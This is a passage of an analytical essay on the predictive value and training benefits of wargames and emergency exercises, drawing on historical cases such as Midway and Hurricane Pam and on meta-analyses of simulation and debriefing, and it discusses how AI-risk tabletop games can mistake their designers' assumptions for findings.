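Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played more than a hundred games of a war between the United States (Blue) and Japan (Orange). Admiral Chester Nimitz studied at the college and later commanded the Pacific Fleet in the real war. Fifteen years after it ended, he told an audience at the college that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks near its end, a remark wargamers have quoted ever since.

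The navy learned from its games that a Blue fleet that rushed across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines tended to arrive worn down and thousands of miles from a dockyard. By the mid-1930s, American planners had turned to a slower advance that captured islands as bases along the way, which is broadly how the United States later fought the Pacific war. The games matched the war partly because officers who had rehearsed this kind of campaign went on to plan it.

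Nimitz's claim is also too strong. At Savo Island in August 1942, a Japanese force attacked at night with guns and torpedoes and sank four Allied cruisers. American officers did not know how far Japan's newest torpedoes could travel, so the college could not have put the right range in its rules. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet too, although American forces had practised a similar air raid in an exercise in 1932. Nimitz said he was confident because people had played the war in so many different ways. Playing many versions is good preparation, but it also makes one of them likely to look like a prediction afterwards.

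The Japanese navy's game before the battle of Midway is the standard example of a warning that commanders ignored. In May 1942, officers rehearsed the operation aboard the battleship *Yamato*. In the game, land-based American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers. The umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and recorded nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, which left *Akagi* only slightly damaged. *Kaga* later returned to play. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

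The details come mainly from a book that Okumiya and Mitsuo Fuchida, a naval airman, wrote after the war. Both had reason to show that senior officers had ignored a warning. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used Japanese operational records in their 2005 history *Shattered Sword* to show that Fuchida's account of the battle was wrong on important points, including his claim that the carriers were about to launch a decisive strike when the bombs fell. This is a reason to be careful with the dice story, though it doesn't prove that he and Okumiya invented it.

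Even if the story is true, Ugaki's ruling was closer to what happened than the dice were. Land-based bombers attacked the Japanese carriers at Midway but hit none of them, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. The dice had produced a similar result, but from land-based bombers, so a commander who took them literally would have worried about the wrong aircraft. Ugaki still should not have been judging the plan, because he was chief of staff of the fleet that would carry it out. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise organisers never to let a game's sponsor adjudicate, and to make sure the home side can lose.

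Their advice about losing applies to Millennium Challenge, a wargame the US Joint Forces Command held in summer 2002 at a cost of about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation. The controllers restored the fleet and restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper stopped directing his side in protest. In its own report, the command later acknowledged that the constraints had led to a scripted outcome.

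It is unclear what the game predicted, although people often describe it as a prediction that the Pentagon suppressed. When the United States invaded Iraq seven months later, no swarm of boats sank its fleet, but Iraq had hardly any navy left. Defenders of the exercise have argued that the simulation placed the ships unrealistically close to the shore. The controllers also had a sensible reason to restart, because thousands of real troops were waiting to carry out the next phase, but that did not justify presenting Blue's eventual victory as a test of the command's new ideas. The episode is good evidence of how an institution treats an unwelcome result, but much weaker evidence of how a war in the Gulf would go.

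### Disaster exercises

In July 2004, FEMA brought officials to Baton Rouge to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, winds reached 120 miles an hour and water poured over the levees, flooding New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city.

The flood in the Pam exercise clearly matched Katrina's, but scientists and engineers had warned of one for years, and the organisers built the scenario on that knowledge. In Pam, the water came over the top of the levees, whereas during Katrina several floodwalls gave way before the water reached their tops. Pam's planners expected more than 60,000 deaths, but Katrina killed between about 1,400 and 1,800 people, depending on the count, partly because most residents had left in time.

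The exercise was more accurate about organisation. The planners recognised that many people without cars would be stranded and that rescuers would need somewhere to take them. They had not finished planning the transport when Katrina came, and a shortage of money had delayed some of the follow-up meetings. Thousands of people then waited days for buses at the Superdome and the convention centre.

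The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a pandemic exercise, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought a new strain of influenza to the United States, where it infected 110 million people and killed 586,000. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, states had trouble requesting supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment for itself. The same problems occurred from early 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

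Crimson Contagion matched the later pandemic less closely in its choice of virus. It simulated influenza, for which manufacturers already produced vaccines every year, while nobody had an approved vaccine for any human coronavirus. Covid-19 eventually killed more than a million Americans. The exercise also came too late to change much, since officials finished a draft report only in October 2019. Its best-known finding, a shortage of masks, was not new. The influenza pandemic of 2009 had run down the national stockpile, which the government never properly refilled, so an inventory would have revealed the shortage without an exercise.

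### The game before the invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, staff and students at the US Marine Corps University played a wargame of such an invasion. The organisers, James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick, described the game in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* on 2 March. By their account, the simulated Russian forces made substantial advances but suffered heavy losses and won no quick victory.

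This is one of the better cases because the result went against a common expectation. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The game's combat and supply rules presumably helped, since they forced players to move columns along real roads and keep them fueled. An analyst impressed by the size of the Russian army could easily overlook those constraints.

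But the article appeared six days into the invasion, when readers already knew that Kyiv had not fallen. It may have described the game honestly and still emphasized the parts that resembled the news. Russia's withdrawal from around Kyiv about a month later is fairer evidence for the game's accuracy, because it had not happened when the article was written. The game provided no evidence on whether Russia would invade, because it began with the invasion.

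### Why a list of hits proves little

Suppose a typical game has a 5% chance of resembling some later event by luck alone. Among 100 games, about five would do so, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Writers would remember those five and have no reason to write about the other 95. To judge wargaming as a method of prediction, a researcher would need a record of every game, and no such record exists.

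Secrecy makes the record worse. Governments classify many military games, and officials marked the draft report on Crimson Contagion as not for disclosure. The *New York Times* published it in March 2020, when its resemblance to current events made it newsworthy. Without the pandemic, it might still be unpublished, like many other reports about disasters that never happened.

Participants in a game can have the same bias. After New Zealand's government split up its electricity company, executives at Contact Energy, one of the successors, role-played how the managers of rival generators would behave. The role-played behaviour differed so much from what the executives believed that they ignored it. One of them later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". He may well have been right, but executives whose role-plays were wrong have little reason to mention them to a researcher.

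Vague findings add to the problem. "Agencies did not coordinate well" has been true of most large emergencies, so a report containing it will seem accurate whatever happens next. The fictional storm's death toll turned out to be wrong, but it was a better kind of prediction because events could clearly disprove it.

An exercise can also change the event it is about, so a successful one may look inaccurate afterwards. If officials at the Pam exercise had arranged the buses in time, fewer people would have been stranded, and the warning might now look exaggerated. Louisiana did improve its traffic plan before Katrina, but Hurricane Ivan had jammed the roads in September 2004, so it is hard to say how much the exercise contributed.

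Perhaps for this reason, experienced wargamers don't usually define success as prediction. Downes-Martin and colleagues' working definition of validity covers whether the organisers followed the design and reported honestly, but not whether the game matched later events. They call a game useful if people act on it in a way that visibly affects national security. This is a reasonable description of influence, but a misleading game could also meet it. They recognise this, and regard a game that appears valid but leads to a bad decision as the real opposite of a good one.

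### People, organisations and machines

The evidence is best for predictions of human decisions, because Green chose disputes without regard to whether role-play would predict them correctly, scored every attempt and compared the scores with chance. His results suggest that several groups acting out a dispute can predict its outcome better than a person thinking about it alone. They apply most directly to parts of an AI exercise such as negotiations between a company and a regulator. They are weaker evidence for exercises about Washington and Beijing, since only one of his eight disputes was between governments. The parties to that dispute could also measure the water they were arguing over, which may not be true of AI capabilities. The nuclear crisis games of the Cold War can't fill this gap, because most of the crises they simulated never happened.

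Many of the most impressive single matches are organisational failures, although nobody has scored them systematically. These matches are to be expected because the agencies in the Hurricane Pam exercise were the real ones, with their real budgets and telephone numbers, and they had the same weaknesses a year later. Similarly, if officials discover in an AI exercise that they lack a legal power, they would probably still lack it in a real event. Exercises should be compared with a cheaper method, such as having an auditor read the plans and ring the numbers. If the auditor would have found the same gap, the exercise may still have been worthwhile for making officials care about it, but it deserves less credit for foresight.

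Players added almost nothing to the games' predictions of physical and technical outcomes. The flood in Pam came from what scientists knew about hurricanes, and the bomb hits at Midway came from dice. When a game's information was wrong, as with the Japanese torpedoes, players could not discover the error by playing. A game could still combine sound technical information into a result that people had not expected, as the Ukraine game seems to have done with roads and fuel.

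AI exercises depend heavily on technical outcomes, and their designers have no model as well tested as a storm-surge model for generating them. Green's 62% also gives no added reason to believe the moves people make when they play an AI agent. His students had never run a steel company, but they knew from ordinary life how it feels to be underpaid or to defend a budget. Someone playing an AI agent has no such experience to draw on.

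## Which skills do exercises measurably build?

An exercise that predicts events poorly can still improve its players' skills. To find out whether it did, researchers need to compare people who practised with similar people who did not, as in the flight studies. Medical researchers have made this comparison hundreds of times, since clinicians can practise on a mannequin and then treat a patient. Researchers who study tabletop exercises have made it far less often, and many have instead asked players how well prepared they feel.

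Evaluators often use Donald Kirkpatrick's scheme to assess separately whether participants enjoyed a course, learned from it, behaved differently at work because of it, and got better results there.

Because studies use different tests, reviewers convert the results to a common scale called the effect size:

*(trained group's average − comparison group's average) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. At an effect size of 0, the average trained person scores the same as the average untrained person. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than 69% of untrained people at an effect size of 0.5, 79% at 0.8 and 88% at 1.2. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large, but these labels don't show whether the difference matters. When scores vary by only a few marks, a difference of one mark can count as a large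 effect.

### Hands-on skill

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies in which 35,226 doctors, nurses, students and other health workers practised on mannequins, plastic models, virtual-reality devices, animals or cadavers. The studies compared simulation with no training, or teaching plus simulation with the same teaching alone. Two thirds of them had no separate comparison group and tested the same people before and after. Only 137 assigned trainees to groups at random.

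In the table, "technique" includes examiners' ratings and economy of movement, and "result" covers whether the procedure worked or how good the finished product was.

| What researchers measured | Studies | Effect size, all studies | Effect size, randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 118 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Speed in a test | 210 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Technique in a test | 426 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
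| Result in a test | 54 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Speed with patients | 20 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Technique with patients | 50 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Effects on patients | 32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Across all the studies, the average trained clinician did better than 86% to 88% of the comparison group on tests, and better than about 79% when treating patients. Her patients' results were better than 69% of the comparison group's, or 64% in the randomised trials.

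Measuring whether exercises build a skill requires a known right answer, and medicine has many. An examiner can see whether a breathing tube is in the windpipe or the gullet. Researchers can also track patients' complications and survival, which are about as close to ground truth as research on training gets.

Where the tests took place probably explains part of the fall from tests to patients. Only about one in six skill measures used a different simulator or setting from the one people trained on, so many of the high scores could include familiarity with the device. A patient's recovery also depends on the illness and on other staff, which dilutes the effect of one person's training. But the fall is less steady than it looks in the first column, because each row comes from a different set of studies. In the randomised trials, the effect on technique with patients was larger than the effect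 on knowledge.

The knowledge figure is roughly half as large in those trials. When a study tests the same people before and after they use a simulator, the measured gain also includes anything else they learned in between and whatever they remember of the first test. Many studies of tabletop exercises have this design, so their results probably overstate the benefit to a similar degree.

In seven studies, technique in a test got worse, and two of those had trained people on one procedure and tested them on another. Cook and colleagues give the example of training on gallbladder removal and testing on appendix removal. The two operations have a good deal in common, yet practice on one did not lead to better performance on the other. Two studies are too few to settle much, but Thorndike's account of transfer would predict this pattern.

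Results varied widely between studies, and Cook and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. They had planned to check whether more realistic simulators worked better, but could not classify realism reliably enough. Training with a lot of feedback often had smaller effects than training with little. They had not expected this and treated it with caution. Other differences between the courses may explain it.

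Comparing simulation with doing nothing is a weak test, and Cook and colleagues questioned the need for more such studies. The following year, they compared simulation with other kinds of teaching in 92 studies and found a much smaller advantage, about 0.3 for knowledge and 0.4 for technique in a test.

A newer review, *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook, 2023), is more favourable. It combined 59 randomised trials from 2011 to 2021 that compared digital simulation with conventional teaching on the same topic. The overall effect size was 0.80, so the average person in the simulation group did better than 79% of those taught conventionally. The trials tested people outside the simulator, on written tests, real patients, cadavers or animals. The effect was 1.16 for experts' ratings of the finished procedure but 0.55 for knowledge. It is unclear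 why these figures are higher than those from the 92 earlier studies. The technology had improved, and the newer review excluded cheaper, simpler simulators, but the trials also varied a great deal.

Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook looked only at tests given straight after training, so their figures do not show how much people remembered a year later. Multi-day courses had an average effect of 0.94, compared with 0.58 for single-day courses. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this isn't firm evidence that longer training works better, though it wouldn't be surprising if it did.

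Research on airway management (keeping a patient's breathing passage open) shows more precisely when simulation is worth using. *Educational Effects of Simulation and Non-Simulation Training in Airway Management* combines trials of simulation, other teaching and no teaching. Both kinds of teaching clearly improved knowledge, and the difference between them was 0.29, small enough to be chance. On how well people performed, simulation beat other teaching by 0.85, and other teaching was no better than none. The margin of error on the 0.85 is very wide, from almost nothing to 1.69, but the result is plausible because someone can learn from a lecture where the tube goes without learning how to insert it.

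### Knowledge and confidence

A tabletop exercise is more like a computer game about running a company than like practicing on a plastic windpipe. Sitzmann's (2011) *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* reviewed 65 studies of games in which adult trainees make decisions in an artificial setting and see the consequences. The studies covered 6,476 people, and their comparison groups ranged from people with no training to people who had learned the same material in another way.

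The average trainee who played the games ranked 11 percentile points above the average of the comparison group on factual knowledge, 14 points above it on knowledge of how to do things, and 9 points above it on retention. On self-efficacy, meaning confidence that they could do the task, the difference was 20 points. Sitzmann (2010) labels these figures as percentage increases in scores in a summary for a trade magazine, but they match the underlying effect sizes, of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, only if they are percentile points. An 11-point gain in knowledge therefore puts the average player ahead of 61% of the comparison group.

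Even these modest gains are probably overestimated. Sitzmann reported strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish studies in which the method worked and leave out those in which it didn't. Also, when the comparison group was taught actively, for example by working through problems, it learned more than the players did. Some of the games' benefit may therefore have come from active participation, which a good seminar can also provide.

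Unlike the knowledge tests, the confidence ratings needed no answer key. Researchers can ask people how confident they are about anything, including a crisis that nobody understands. This convenience presumably helps explain why researchers so often measure confidence when they study exercises.

A test is better evidence of what people learned from an exercise than their own ratings are. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) combined studies that compared people's ratings of their own knowledge with what they had learned. The ratings were only moderately related to learning, and more closely related to how motivated people were and how much they had liked the course. This was still true when people practised rating themselves and got feedback on their accuracy. Someone who says she learned a lot from an exercise is therefore mostly reporting that she enjoyed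 it or found it worthwhile.

Participants' confidence and approval can make an exercise look successful even when their knowledge has barely improved. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* reports a small study in which 18 residents took part in a tabletop exercise, with questionnaires before and after. The average score on the medical questions rose from 63% to 64%, while average confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. Every resident who answered the second questionnaire agreed that the exercise was an effective teaching tool.

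Only 13 residents returned that second questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in knowledge. The residents' confidence may also have been justified, since talking through a mass-casualty incident could have taught them whom to call, which a medical quiz may not test. The study can't show whether it was.

Other tabletop exercises have taught facts. In *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals scored higher on knowledge of emerging infectious diseases after the programme. Its designers built the exercise to convey specific information, which may be why it worked. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a review of disaster training, includes a study in which lectures combined with tabletop exercises improved preparedness more than lectures alone.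 This is a better comparison than testing a single group twice, but if the combined course was longer, the extra teaching time could account for some of the benefit.

### Procedures and coordination

Emergency planners mostly want people to know the plan, understand each other's jobs and work together, and they claim the most for exercises in these areas. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures, felt more competent and better understood their own and their partners' roles. Organisations most often benefited by discovering gaps in their plans. According to the review, it is "not clear" whether the individual improvements last or lead to a better response in an emergency, and only a few of the studies examined this.

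In their 2024 rapid review, *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, Waring, Moisi and colleagues also noted that little systematic work had examined whether full-scale exercises develop knowledge and skills. These exercises are the most expensive kind and involve simulated casualties and several agencies.

*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, a review of 36 studies by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, concludes that this cheaper method produces comparable learning outcomes. In Emergo, hospital staff move figures representing casualties around whiteboards that stand for the incident site and the wards. Each figure carries details of an injury and how long it takes to treat, so staff have to find a bed and a surgeon as they would in a live exercise.

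The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Almost half of the studies were qualitative, relying on observation or on what participants said in the debrief. Six tested participants before and after the exercise. Five reported results without explaining how they were obtained. Ratwatte and colleagues did not grade the quality of any of the studies, which is normal for a review of this type. They found that both methods produced similar lists of benefits, such as clarifying roles and finding gaps in plans, but one method could still teach far more than the other. The conclusion may well be right, since it fits research on simulator fidelity, but it needs a trial in which similar staff do one type of exercise or the other and then take the same test.

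Some of the better measurements come from *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, in which four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two exercises at least four months apart. The scenarios were a major road accident and a terrorist attack, with about 50 casualties in each. Four assessors watched the staff and checked their actions against a list. The pharmacies completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second. They took 23 minutes to assemble a crisis team the first time and 5 minutes the second.

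These are measurements of behaviour taken months apart, but they cover only four pharmacies, with no comparison group that skipped the first exercise. Staff could have improved partly because they knew roughly what the assessors were looking for. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies also wrote a disaster plan and the fourth improved the one it had, so staff may have become more skilled or may have followed a better document. Either would help a hospital, but a pharmacy that wrote the plan without an exercise might have gained almost as much.

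The assessors also needed a standard for correct responses, and the team that wrote the scenarios supplied it. This kind of checklist is only an indirect measure of ground truth, because it records what experienced people believe a pharmacy should do. A high score therefore means that staff followed good professional opinion. For a road accident, that opinion is based on many earlier accidents.

Researchers can sometimes study a real event that happens soon after an exercise. On 22 March 2017, 108 health-service staff, mainly commanders, attended a tabletop exercise in Manchester called Elsa. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated a suicide bombing and a gun attack at the city's airport, with 187 casualties. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. On 22 May, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and leaving 116 in need of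 hospital treatment.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had attended an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. Interviewees said they had followed the plan they had recently practised, felt sure of their roles and helped colleagues who had missed the exercises.

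The paper overstates its findings when it calls them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Its main measures were people's opinions about their training, equipment, role clarity and performance, and about how well their organisations had performed. Commanders were more likely than ward staff to attend Elsa, and they might have felt better prepared anyway. People who thought the exercises had helped may also have been more willing to answer a survey about them. The interviews are still of some use, because a person who says she used a particular plan is describing an action, not just a feeling. An objective test would compare that account with the ambulance records, which should show where each casualty went and when.

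Recent studies of tabletop exercises have mostly relied on questionnaires. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses*, put 90 Chinese nurses from 30 institutions through a four-and-a-half-hour competitive exercise and collected data from 85 of them, partly with a scale of satisfaction and self-confidence. In India, the programme in *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation* produced large improvements on a questionnaire among 78 health workers and administrators. The programme also included lectures and walkthroughs, and there was no untrained group, so the results do not show what the figurines contributed. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, staff responsible for places such as care homes reported feeling much readier to handle an outbreak,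 but the study did not measure whether their practice changed.

That last check would have been feasible, because one of the topics was how soon to give residents antiviral drugs during an outbreak, and a home's records would show the delay. Controlled studies of what professional wargames teach their players seem to be even scarcer, and a check against real outcomes would be harder there because few officers ever fight the battle they rehearsed.

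### Learning from the debrief

Organisers often say that most of the learning in an exercise happens in the debrief. The evidence on debriefs is much better, because many researchers have compared people who had a debrief with people who did the same task without one.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples, totalling 2,136 people or teams. It defined debriefs strictly, excluding diary-keeping. Participants had to work things out for themselves rather than just receive a verdict, and the purpose had to be improvement, not appraisal. The discussion had to concern specific events and draw on more than one source of information, such as several team members, an observer or a video.

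The average effect size was 0.67, or 0.54 without three samples whose effects were implausibly large (2.8 to 4.7). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli translate 0.67 into a 25% improvement in performance, which again means 25 percentile points. The average person or team with a debrief did better than 75% of those without, even though the debriefs lasted only 18 minutes on average.

Most of the samples compared people with their own earlier performance, which usually improves with practice even without a debrief. But the 17 samples with a separate comparison group had about the same average effect, 0.72, or 0.52 without outliers. Debriefs worked about as well after real work as after simulations. The effect was larger with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), but only two samples lacked a facilitator, so this comparison is close to worthless.

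A larger review by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur, published in 2021, covered 61 studies with 3,499 individuals and 915 teams and found an average effect of 0.79. It covered several kinds of training outcome, not just task performance, so the higher figure doesn't mean that debriefs had become more effective. The two reviews' findings on recordings differ. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs with and without video or similar aids. Keiser and Arthur found that an objective record of what people had done was one of two features that consistently helped. The other was matching the debrief to whoever was meant to improve, the individual or the team.

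Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs had an average effect of 0.58 on objective measures of performance, such as game scores or hospital records, and 1.07 on subjective ratings. The gap seems more likely to come from generous ratings by people who know about a debrief, or have just enjoyed one, than from improvements that only a human judge can see. Evaluations that rely on ratings alone therefore probably overstate the benefits of an exercise.

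Objective measures like these depend on somebody knowing what good performance is. A trainee who is told that her patient's oxygen was falling for two minutes before she noticed can do better next time. If nobody knows whether a team's decision was right, a debrief can teach less, but the team can still examine how it reached the decision. Suppose a crisis team recommends closing a port. A recording may show that one member said the hospitals get their medicines through that port and that nobody replied. The team can learn to respond to such remarks whether or not closing the port was wise. If players wrote down their assumptions before deciding, the group may find that two of them supported the same plan for incompatible reasons.

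Both are facts about how the team worked. The debrief studies suggest that people can improve by discussing such facts, but in most of those studies the participants then repeated a scored task. A team that communicates better will probably make better decisions on average, but the research does not show how much better when the decision has no agreed answer.

### Judgment under uncertainty

In a new kind of crisis, senior officials most need skill at judging what might happen and deciding what to do before they know. The closest controlled research is on scenario planning, in which people work through several stories about the future before making a decision. Scenario planning usually involves no role-play, but the mental exercise is similar.

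Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher, reported experiments in 1993 in which business students estimated ranges for uncertain quantities before and after constructing scenarios. Their ranges generally became wider. This looks like an improvement, because people are usually overconfident. When people are asked for ranges they are 90% certain contain the answer, the answer falls outside far more than 10% of the time.

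A wider range is not automatically better. One standard way to score a 90% range is to take its width and add 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Suppose a planner forecasts that a power line will take 10 to 20 months to build, then widens the range to 5 to 40 months after a scenario exercise. If the line takes 18 months, her first range scores 10 and her second scores 35, so the exercise made her forecast worse. If it takes 25 months, the first scores 110 and the second 35. The scenarios helped only if she had been too confident to begin with, which nobody can tell from the widths alone.

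In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf used a test that avoids this problem. They found that scenario planning made management students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In the best-known demonstration of framing, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two ways of fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the descriptions mentioned how many people would be saved, 72% preferred the safe option, but only 22% did when equivalent descriptions mentioned how many would die.

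Researchers can measure framing effects without knowing the best choice, because if a person's choice depends on the wording, her reasoning is flawed whatever the best choice is. Framing is therefore one of the few aspects of judgment that researchers can test for events that have never happened. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a person can be consistently wrong. Meissner and Wulf also reported that scenario planning improved decision quality, which is much harder to establish without knowing how the decisions would have turned out.

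In field experiments reported in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked experts who plan freight transport to judge long-term investments in infrastructure. After considering several scenarios, the experts tended to prefer more flexible options. This result is more relevant to real planners than the student experiments are, because the participants were professionals considering the kind of decision they make at work.

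Flexibility is often sensible when the future is uncertain, but it costs money. As with the decision to disconnect a data centre, it is worth paying for only if the chance of needing it is high enough. The scenarios may have reminded the experts that their forecast could be wrong, or they may have made unlikely futures seem likelier than they are. Either would produce the same preference. (Imagining a future vividly can distort people's estimates of its probability, so this is a real possibility.)

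Researchers can measure judgment properly when real outcomes become known. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, which began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or no training. They then scored thousands of forecasts about international politics against what happened, and the trained volunteers were more accurate. People can evidently improve their judgment under uncertainty. But the training was a brief course on topics such as how often similar events had occurred in the past, not an exercise, and events would settle the questions fairly soon.

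### From the strongest evidence to the weakest

The evidence is by far the strongest for hands-on skills. Hundreds of studies have tested them, more than a hundred of them randomised, and some also measured effects on the trainees' patients. Those effects are smaller than the effects on tests but still worthwhile. Flight training would also belong here, because it has measured savings in flying hours.

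After the evidence for hands-on skill, the next strongest evidence is that people improve at a task by discussing their last attempt. It covers both teams and individuals, and the effect remains when researchers use objective measures. It is weaker mainly because fewer studies assigned people at random.

Knowledge comes next. The individual studies are often good, and people can almost certainly learn facts and rules from a simulation. But they can also learn them from a well-run class, and the added benefit of a simulation is modest. For games, publication bias inflates estimates of that benefit.

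The evidence is weaker for procedures and coordination, even though they are the main reason emergency services hold exercises, because very few studies have both a comparison group and a measurement of what people did. Rehearsing a plan probably helps people carry it out, and the results from the Swiss pharmacies suggest that it does.

Judgment under uncertainty ranks last. A few experiments have shown that scenarios change how people judge. The change is clearly an improvement for framing, but the experiments didn't show that it was one for confidence ranges or flexible options. Self-reported confidence rises more reliably than almost anything else, but it isn't a skill, so it doesn't belong in the ranking.

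This ranking closely follows how easily researchers can find the right answer. Surgeons have one within minutes, while a planner may wait 20 years. The ranking therefore reflects what researchers have been able to measure as well as what exercises can do. Exercises might build judgment better than any other skill, but researchers would have trouble detecting that with studies like these.

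## How can an unvalidated exercise teach the wrong lessons?

People learn from an exercise whether or not its events are realistic. Reports of real wake encounters showed that American Airlines' simulator exercise was exaggerated. Organisers of an AI exercise have no such reports, so they need to know where mistakes in an exercise usually come from and check for them in other ways.

### Assumptions that return as findings

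Suppose an exercise ends, like Intelligence Rising, with a die roll to decide whether an advanced AI is safe. The designers don't know the real odds, so they pick a one-in-three chance, where a roll of one or two means the AI is safe. After 30 games, about ten have ended well. An organiser then tells an audience that humanity survived only a third of the time, although that figure comes from the designers' guess.

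The count would have been about ten even if real AI systems were almost always safe, or almost never. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why it is not evidence:

*odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (chance of this result if real AI is dangerous ÷ chance of this result if real AI is safe)*

The die behaves the same way in either case, so the fraction equals 1 and the count gives nobody a reason to change their mind. Chance variation can still make the count look informative. A set of 30 games will usually produce between 7 and 13 good endings, and someone who sees 7 in one year and 12 in the next may start looking for a cause.

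The circularity is harder to notice when players' choices affect the odds. Suppose that 15 of the 30 groups pause development before finishing the AI, and that the rules may reward pausing. The table shows the expected number of good endings under different rules when the players behave the same way in every row.

| Chance of a safe AI without a pause | Chance with a pause | Expected good endings in 30 games |
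|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 5 |
| 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 15 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 in 6 | 20 |
| 5 in 6 | 5 in 6 | 25 |

Under the second set of rules, an analyst would find that pausing doubled the survival rate, but the designers had written that effect into the rulebook. The exercise showed only that half the groups paused.

Organisers can deal with much of this by publishing the odds and varying them between sessions. If groups pause just as often when told the odds are good as when told they are bad, that is a finding about the players. The organisers can then report how the ending depends on the assumed odds, as the table does, instead of giving a single survival rate.

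Telling players that the odds are invented may help less than expected. In a study published in 2006, the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students short stories containing false statements about the world, then a general-knowledge test. Warning students about errors in the stories did not make them less likely to repeat those errors on the test. Having them press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it. A facilitator could try something similar in the debrief by having players mark which of the main events were invented.

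### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

Even a single game can shift players' estimates, because picturing an event tends to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Each group rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, even though they had learned nothing new about the election (Carroll, 1978).

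Imagining can affect behaviour too. In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported on a door-to-door experiment about cable television. Some householders only heard about its benefits, while others were also asked to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. The groups were small, but the result suggests that an exercise could make officials more ready to act without giving them a better reason to.

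Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Cialdini and two colleagues told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. After an AI exercise, players might therefore overestimate the likelihood of a spectacular cyberattack and underestimate that of a gradual failure they had trouble picturing.

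Scripts cause a related problem because they contain many connected events. Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one is alone, and Tversky and Kahneman called judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment from their 1983 paper, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers) was 0.14% for the suspension but 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

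An exercise script works in the same way. If a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%. Players see all six steps happen and have a plausible reason for each, so they can easily leave thinking the outcome was close to inevitable. Tversky and Kahneman found a fairly easy remedy, which is to ask for counts instead of percentages. In another problem, about heart attacks among men of different ages, roughly two thirds of people committed the fallacy when they estimated percentages, but only about a quarter did when they estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description. A facilitator could ask players to estimate in how many of 100 similar crises each step would happen.

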